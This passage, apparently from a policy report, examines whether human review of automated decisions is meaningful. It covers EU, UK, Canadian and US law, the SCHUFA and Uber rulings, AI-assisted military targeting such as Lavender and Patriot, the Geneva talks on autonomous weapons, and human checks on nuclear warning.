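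These results make new staff a greater worry than experienced ones. A caseworker with ten years' practice may lose some skill, but a recruit who has always seen the machine's answer may never learn to judge a file. An office could have recruits decide cases alone for their first months and compare their answers with the machine's afterwards.

The obvious remedy for everyone else is to practise without the machine, though there is little direct evidence on how much practice they need. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they often had trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The equivalent task for a caseworker is working out what the evidence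 in a file shows, so practice should probably focus on that rather than on entering data or operating the override button.

The EDPS checklist recommends testing staff periodically without the system and rotating them between tasks. Old files with known answers are the safest test material, because no claimant or patient loses the system's help. Doctors who do colonoscopies can practise on recordings, though these don't test how well they move the camera. The results are most useful if the organisation also tested its staff before they started using the system, which it can do during a silent trial. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether a reviewer who now catches 70 percent of errors used to catch more.

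## What the law requires of the human part

Organisations can mostly decide how much power to give their reviewers, but for some decisions the law sets a minimum. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act instead specifies what the person overseeing a machine must be able to do, whether or not that person makes the decision.

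### Article 22 of the GDPR

When software refuses an online loan application, Article 22 covers the refusal only if the bank based it solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, quotes EU guidelines under which a company can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". The decision still counts as automated if an employee routinely passes on the software's result and has no actual influence on it.

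The refusal must also have a legal effect or affect her in a similarly significant way. Cutting off a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR gives the refusal of online credit as an example of a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation normally has neither kind of effect.

If the refusal meets both tests, the bank can automate it only if automation is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. "Necessary" means more than convenient, so a bank that could easily have staff read its applications may struggle to use the contract exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use this exception even where a person could have made the decision. If the software relies on sensitive data such as health records, the bank needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

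A bank that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must still let the customer give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. If a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The customer can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025, in a case about a refused phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible account of how the company used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

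Human review therefore has two functions in this kind of law. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that it helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something the organisation may have to provide. Oddly, this means that if a loan officer considers the application before the bank refuses it, the woman loses her right under Article 22 to have someone consider it afterwards. That is fair if he read it. Article 22 still protects her if he didn't, although she has no easy way to find out how he handled it.

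### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely a consumer is to repay. An applicant who had been refused by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, called the details a trade secret and said the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would escape Article 22 by not making the refusals itself, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

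The judgment extends the rule to some machines that advise people, although the rule seemed to cover only machines that decide alone. But it leaves open how heavily people must rely on the machine's advice for the rule to apply, and a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of reliance. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing a score, the score changed few decisions. Hardly any applicant could show whether the score made a difference. The lender could test this by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, so it makes sense to expect the lender to provide that evidence.

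### Uber's reviewers

Uber says that people review its decisions to suspend drivers. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this in a case about drivers dismissed for alleged fraud, but the city's Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber staff in Krakow had made the decisions remotely, without giving the drivers a chance to be heard. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found that the reviews were only symbolic and that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

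The appeal rulings, which also concerned the ride-hailing company Ola, covered much more than dismissals. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the processes that the court treated as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating a "fraud probability score".

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and the Dutch data protection authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824.99 million for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, also worked on the case. Its notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), explains that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud and had deactivated others, temporarily or permanently,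 for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and concluded that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation.

Uber denies much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it *no longer* deactivates drivers permanently by automated means alone, which seems inconsistent with its statement to Reuters that it never did.

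Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority hasn't published a total. Cripps' *Uber's €825 million fine* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the fine is about 1.9 percent of turnover, less than half the 4 percent maximum. Uber has stopped the infringements and appealed.

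The 2023 ruling is more useful to an employer who wants to know how much review is enough, because the company in that case had reviewers and still lost. The fine concerns decisions that, according to the authority, nobody took part in. This remedy is also slow, as six years passed between the complaint and the fine. None of the money goes to the drivers. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

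### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whether they make decisions or only assist with them. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing, courts and medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

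Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. A benefit office could let software decide claims while a trained official monitors it, if Article 22 of the GDPR allows that. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if it considers two checks disproportionate.

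Requiring both people to agree is stricter than the rule in Utah's prescription pilot, where one doctor's approval was enough. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 1 percent of false matches, compared with 19 percent under Utah's rule. Requiring agreement also means missing more true matches. If each reviewer recognises 90 percent of them, both will recognise only 81 percent. Those extra misses are justified when a false match can lead to an arrest. However, two people who look very alike will probably fool both reviewers, so the real protection is weaker than the calculation suggests.

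The Act does not specify how many minutes a reviewer needs. As Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop*, an override nobody has time to use provides little assurance.

### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that assess compliance. The table applies the new dates to four examples. The dates come from the official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

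| System | Duties under Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Hiring software that comes onto the market in 2028 | From the start, since the rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| A new medical device, such as high-risk software that reads scans | From 2 August 2028 |
| A benefit office's software, in use before December 2027 and unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
| An employer's software, in use before December 2027 and unchanged | None until its design changes significantly |

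The last row shows a serious gap. An employer with an old system may never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act, even though old systems have had more time to go out of date. But vendors update software often, and some updates will be significant enough to trigger the duties.

The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any individual's level, which is a low standard for a reviewer whose sign-off is supposed to protect someone.

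Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in an important decision about them. The Omnibus left this article's date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of the right before December 2027.

### Britain moves from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as reported in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

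A British bank can now let software refuse a loan without showing that automation is necessary for the contract. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must also tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says this involvement requires a reviewer who is trained to understand the system and its limits, takes the relevant data into account, and has the discretion and authority to alter the decision before it takes effect. The reviewer must do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and having designed the system doesn't count as involvement.

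By these criteria, most of an overloaded reviewer's work is automated decision-making. The reviewer in the earlier example had time to examine 23 of her 180 daily files, so she wasn't meaningfully involved in the other 157. Her employer would have to give the people in those files the safeguards or hire more reviewers. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* presents this as a choice for employers, and either option is better than pretending that the reviews are meaningful. But an employer that overestimates what its reviewers can do will give people neither a proper review nor the safeguards.

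Ministers can also decide by regulation whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case, subject to Parliament's approval. They could use this power to require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each file, or to accept a process that the ICO would reject.

Police and other law enforcement bodies have similar rules under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but only for decisions with an adverse effect. They can skip the safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect would prejudice an investigation. In that case, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves the reviewer without the suspect's account, which is often the information the machine lacked.

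The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report from September, calls the existing law "patchy and confused". Crick explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine's output. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee also recommends prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty on organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. The duty to disclose would help most, because people can't challenge an automated decision they don't know about. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

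### Canada and the American states

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal software that makes or assists administrative decisions. A department fills in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, depending largely on how serious and how reversible its effects are. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

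This sensibly ties the human role to what is at stake rather than to how much the machine already does. But departments score their own systems, so a department that underestimates a system's impact can lawfully leave people out of the decision. Even when a person must make the final decision, the rule doesn't ensure that they examine the case.

In the United States, the rules vary by state and often by industry. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use software in place of people to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. By 1 January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using the software this way and usually let people opt out, though in many cases they can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with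 other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Like the EU and British rules, they set no minimum time for the person to do this.

Several states have stricter rules for health insurance. In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's software must consider the patient's own history instead of relying only on group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial and exercise independent judgment. Texas goes furthest and bars automated systems from making these denials even in part.

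A doctor's signature can still be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment would rule out such a process, but someone would have to obtain the records to prove a violation.

| Rule | Trigger | Human duty | Remedy for the person affected |
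|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Usually to intervene on request, if an exception permits automation | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system, even if a person decides | Competent oversight, with power to override or stop; two people verify biometric matches | Explanation of the system's part, under Article 86 |
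| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | To intervene on request | Information, representations, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| Canada's directive | A federal administrative decision that software makes or assists | To make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Explanation, existing appeal routes |
| California's privacy rules | Software replaces people in a significant decision | To hear appeals, if the business offers them instead of an opt-out | Notice, explanation, opt-out or appeal |
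| State rules on health insurance | A denial of care as medically unnecessary | A clinician decides | Existing insurance appeals |

### Advisers and nominal reviewers

A machine that only advises usually falls outside Article 22, the British articles and California's privacy rules, so an organisation can avoid their safeguards by adding a human reviewer. The laws don't count a nominal reviewer, but the organisation is the first to judge whether its own reviewer is nominal, and the person affected sees only a letter signed by an official.

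In Poland's profiling of jobseekers, staff rarely changed the computer's result. Under the EU guidelines, involving a clerk doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 if the clerk has no actual influence over it. But a low override rate doesn't prove that clerks lacked influence, so a regulator would also have to examine how they worked.

EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Improvement is easier to test than a reviewer's authority, but even a small improvement would meet this definition unless someone specifies how much is enough. Office B's reviewers in the earlier example would meet it even though they accepted 104 errors.

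The AI Act and Canada's directive avoid this problem because they also cover machines that assist, so adding a reviewer doesn't remove an organisation's duties under either. This is the better technique for advisers, provided someone checks compliance.

### Second opinions

Most of these laws assume that a person looks at a machine's output and then accepts or rejects it. When the person and the machine instead judge a case separately, the person has plainly taken part in the decision, and she can't have deferred to an output she hasn't seen. An agency that works this way should find it easier to show meaningful involvement, since it has a record of what she thought before seeing the output.

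The arrangement fits the AI Act less well, because under Article 14 overseers should be able to interpret the system's output, while a tie-breaker works best without knowing which answer came from the machine. An organisation can resolve this by giving the two jobs to different people. The tie-breaker decides individual cases without knowing the source of each answer, and an overseer with access to all the outputs watches for faults and can stop the system.

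The rule on biometric matches comes closest to requiring separate judgments. The two people judge separately from each other, but both already know that the machine has reported a match. They would probably catch more false matches if the police mixed in some pairs of photographs that the machine had rejected, so that seeing a pair no longer implied that the machine had matched it.

### Gatekeepers that nobody notices

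If software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and a manager chooses among the other 100, the software alone made the decision on those 900. *AI and recruitment*, a note by the British law firm Edwin Coe, calls CV screening a textbook example of automated decision-making and says many organisations use such tools without recognising their duties. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO reached a similar view of hiring tools and said employers would need more safeguards than its evidence suggested they had.

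Software can make an automated decision about people without refusing them anything. ICO's *What is ADM* treats software that ranks patients by predicted risk as making automated decisions if it determines their priority without meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, a benefit office that uses scores to choose whom to investigate may be making an automated decision before any official opens a file. The Amsterdam ruling on fraud scores supports this reading. An office could reply that being checked isn't a significant effect, which is reasonable if the check is a quick phone call, but not if the office stops a family's payments while it investigates.

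If a European breast screening service adopted the method of Spain's AITIC trial in routine care and left low-risk exams unread, the software alone would clear the women who had those exams. That would probably count as an automated decision based on health data, so the service would need each woman's explicit consent or a law that authorises the practice.

Two exemptions could leave gatekeepers outside these rules. The AI Act doesn't treat a system as high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, and a vendor might describe sorting applications as preparatory. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so most software that scores applicants should still count as high-risk. Under the ICO's draft, software isn't making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that people have set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. iTutorGroup's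 alleged age limits for job applicants were also a simple rule. Discrimination law still covers such a rule, but an applicant who isn't told about it is unlikely to bring a claim.

### Final decision-makers

The laws differ most on whether machines may decide alone. The GDPR bans this by default, Britain allows it with safeguards, Canada allows it where the impact is low, and American insurance rules bar machines from issuing denials but often let them approve. The American approach suits health insurance because a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. It would suit prescriptions badly, since a wrong renewal can be more dangerous than a refusal that sends the patient to a doctor.

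Where the law lets a machine decide, it relies heavily on the affected person to object, and the American insurance figures show that few patients did. Neither Article 22 nor the British articles expressly require an organisation to audit a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

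## Decisions to use force: targeting and nuclear launch

Most of these laws don't cover warfare. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions, but they don't specify how much of this a machine may do. Several safeguards that help elsewhere are also missing. Nobody can reverse a death, a person on a target list can't appeal, and an operator may have only seconds to object.

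Software can enter an attack at several points, with a different role at each.

| What the machine does | Example | Role | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominates targets | Lavender, as Israeli officers described it | Gatekeeper | Whether to attack someone on the list |
| Recommends a strike | Software that matches a target with an aircraft and a bomb | Adviser | Whether to accept the plan |
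| Selects and attacks without further approval | Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives on them | Final decision-maker | When and where to launch it |

Published accounts of targeting contain little about machines as independent second opinions, although nuclear warning depends on something similar.

### Lists of people to attack

The main danger of a machine that nominates targets is to the people it selects, whereas the main danger of a gatekeeper in cancer screening is that nobody looks at the cases it clears. Suppose 10,000 of the 500,000 adults in a region are fighters, and software flags 90 percent of the fighters and clears 99 percent of the civilians. Its list would contain 9,000 fighters and 4,900 civilians. More than a third of the people on the list would be civilians, and someone would have to identify them before an attack.

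In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described one such system, Lavender, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and marked up to 37,000 early in the war. Officers had manually checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent were linked to armed groups. The army then allowed staff to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

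One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human". At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The check would have missed most of the errors the officers described, such as a civil defence worker whose phone use resembled a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

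The Israeli military denied this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm before each strike.

The two accounts conflict on what the software did and on how carefully people checked it. Abraham's sources were anonymous, but they described their own work in detail, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that staff followed it. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened could settle much of the dispute, but the military hasn't published them.

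Identifying targets more accurately wouldn't have solved every problem the officers described. Two of them said that, early in the war, the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. If so, people set that threshold, and a machine that made no errors would still have applied it.

Software that recommends strikes can also leave people little time to decide. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco described how an American army corps used the Maven system to find and manage targets. About 20 people could do work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. If the 20 people split these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Commanders could use the time saved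 to examine each target more carefully, but a goal set in decisions per hour encourages them to examine each one less carefully.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has two firing modes. In one, an operator approves each launch, and in the other, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one in each mode.

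In March 2003 an air defence battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile diving towards the battery's radar. The jet didn't answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited. A person made the decision to fire, but had little information beyond the computer's classification because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

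In April, another battery tracked what looked like a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had put launchers on standby after the first accident, but now ordered this crew to make its launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available. There was no ballistic missile, and the Patriots killed an American pilot, Nathan White, in his F/A-18.

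Operators in that position can stop the machine but lack the knowledge and time to review its decisions effectively. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile. With so many flights, even a very low rate of mistaking aircraft for missiles was likely to kill someone.

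The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, so banning automatic fire would have been a poor answer. Crews could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and required confirmation from a second source before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. That would have helped protect the Tornado, but White's case also required a better check on whether the missile existed.

### Whether to delegate the decision

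Missile defence is the easiest case for delegating decisions to machines. Scharre reports that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire on their own, under human supervision, when attacks come too fast for people to approve each shot. These weapons mostly target missiles and rockets, which could kill a ship's crew in the time a person would need to make a careful decision.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, because it doesn't need to protect itself, and that it doesn't act from fear or revenge. He cites a US Army survey from Iraq in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman (2013) add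 that a ban on autonomous weapons could mean giving up technology that spares civilians.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, replied in 2012 that robots can't reliably recognise civilians or judge whether the harm to them is excessive. The first objection is weaker now because machines have become much better at recognition. The second is still a serious objection because judging excess means weighing lives against a military gain, and no later observation can show that the answer was right. Arkin's argument also depends on commanders using greater accuracy to be more careful, when they might use it to attack more people instead.

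Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a machine shouldn't have the power of life and death over people even if it made fewer mistakes than humans. He thought a person about to be killed is owed a decision by someone who can grasp what killing means. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) replied that an autonomous weapon violates its victims' dignity no more than a conventional weapon with the same effects. An artillery crew often can't see whom it is shelling. This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading. But the comparison with artillery might equally be a reason to object to some shelling, and Heyns can still ask for a human decision wherever one is possible.

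In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a machine that chooses its own targets. The programmer may have warned of the risk, the commander can't predict what the machine will choose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. This is an early version of the responsibility gap argument. Anderson and Waxman reply that individual criminal guilt is only one form of accountability, and that states must also answer for the weapons they use. Courts can also hold commanders responsible for deploying a weapon with a known error rate in a crowded street, but only if someone records the rate and investigates the deaths.

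Delegation could also start or widen a war. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer (2017) warn that two opposing autonomous forces might react to each other faster than people could intervene, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes. In war games run by Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with a crew. The games show a benefit of keeping crews out of danger, but they don't test what happens when machines choose the response, because the drones had remote human pilots.

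Letting machines decide to use force is easiest to justify for defense against incoming missiles, where speed is essential. It is hardest to justify for weapons that seek out people, because an attacker choosing whom to kill can often wait.

### Human judgment and human control

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack, but senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons supervised by an operator are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases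 of urgent military need.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, then let the weapon find its own targets.

Supporters of meaningful human control want people to keep influence over what happens after launch. The tracking and tracing conditions are one attempt to define that influence. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the demand more concrete by proposing a ban on weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and on those designed or used to target people. For other weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of use, along with supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

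A Patriot missile-defence system restricted to incoming missiles could satisfy both the American policy and the ICRC's position. The two differ most over a drone that searches a town for fighters, which the American policy could permit after review and the ICRC would ban. The word "appropriate" in the American policy gives commanders useful flexibility, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

### The November 2026 decision in Geneva

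Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Before the November conference, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) also reports, in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late October.

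On 21 November the convention's 128 members agreed only to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work should clarify which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow with restrictions.

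The members postponed deciding whether the text will be binding until they have drafted it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing law already covers the technology. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, and called the outcome "watered-down". The ICRC also regretted the outcome and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

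The decision is a modest advance, since experts now have a deadline for writing a text. But any member can still block a binding protocol. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.

### Warning of a nuclear attack

A promise that only a person will order a nuclear launch covers only the last step of a longer process. Sensors first have to detect an attack, then software and officers decide whether the signal is real, and advisers present the options. In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a launch. A land-based missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and the president might have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. If machines did all the earlier work, they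 would determine which warnings and options reached the president, who would have almost no way to check them.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre when its computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

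Petrov had no authority to launch; his job was to assess the warning for those who did. A promise that humans will make launch decisions does not cover that assessment. He could overrule the computer because he had knowledge it lacked and another source to consult. His success doesn't prove that officers can generally recognize a false warning. He later put the odds that the warning was real at about even, and he thought colleagues with a purely military education might have passed it on.

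A second source of warning matters because real attacks are far rarer than false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and satellites would detect an attack 99 percent of the time but give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 percent. If an equally accurate and fully independent radar also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 91 percent, which still leaves about a 9 percent chance that a retaliatory launch would answer an attack that had not happened.

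American warning practice relies on confirmation from both satellites and radar. This helped in 1979, when a training scenario got into the live warning system and officers found no attack in the sensors' own data. But if one AI model combines both feeds into a single assessment, a fault in the model can make the satellites and radar appear to agree. Officers would then need separate access to the original data and time to read it.

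Automation could give leaders more time to decide on a nuclear response by processing signals faster. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that new weapons had shortened the time for a response so much that the United States should consider an automated system with decisions made in advance. The Soviet Union had built a similar system, Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Once leaders had activated it, Perimeter would check for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. If it found both, officers in a bunker could order a launch. The officers would make the final decision, but they might know little beyond what the system reported.

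### What the United States and China have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was valuable as a shared position between rivals, but a country could honour it while automating everything the decision depends on.

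Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in talks in September 2026. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the results an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The incident channel could help one side check whether an alarming event was an accident, if the other side answers in time.

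The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

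Xi's reported remarks were more general. In China's summary of the September talks, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Neither side has explained how the agreement on military decisions will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

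Bessent's wording is vague enough that a 20-second check would "involve" a human, and an army could decide that a strike on one suspected militant isn't a "major" action. His quoted remarks also didn't mention nuclear warning.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a separate dialogue on reducing nuclear risks after a joint meeting the same day. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps for managing those risks, and none of the points the article lists concerns AI. The three governments could use the dialogue to extend the 2024 commitment to warning and assessment. Each could start by promising that its officers can always compare the original data from at least two independent kinds of sensor before they report an attack.
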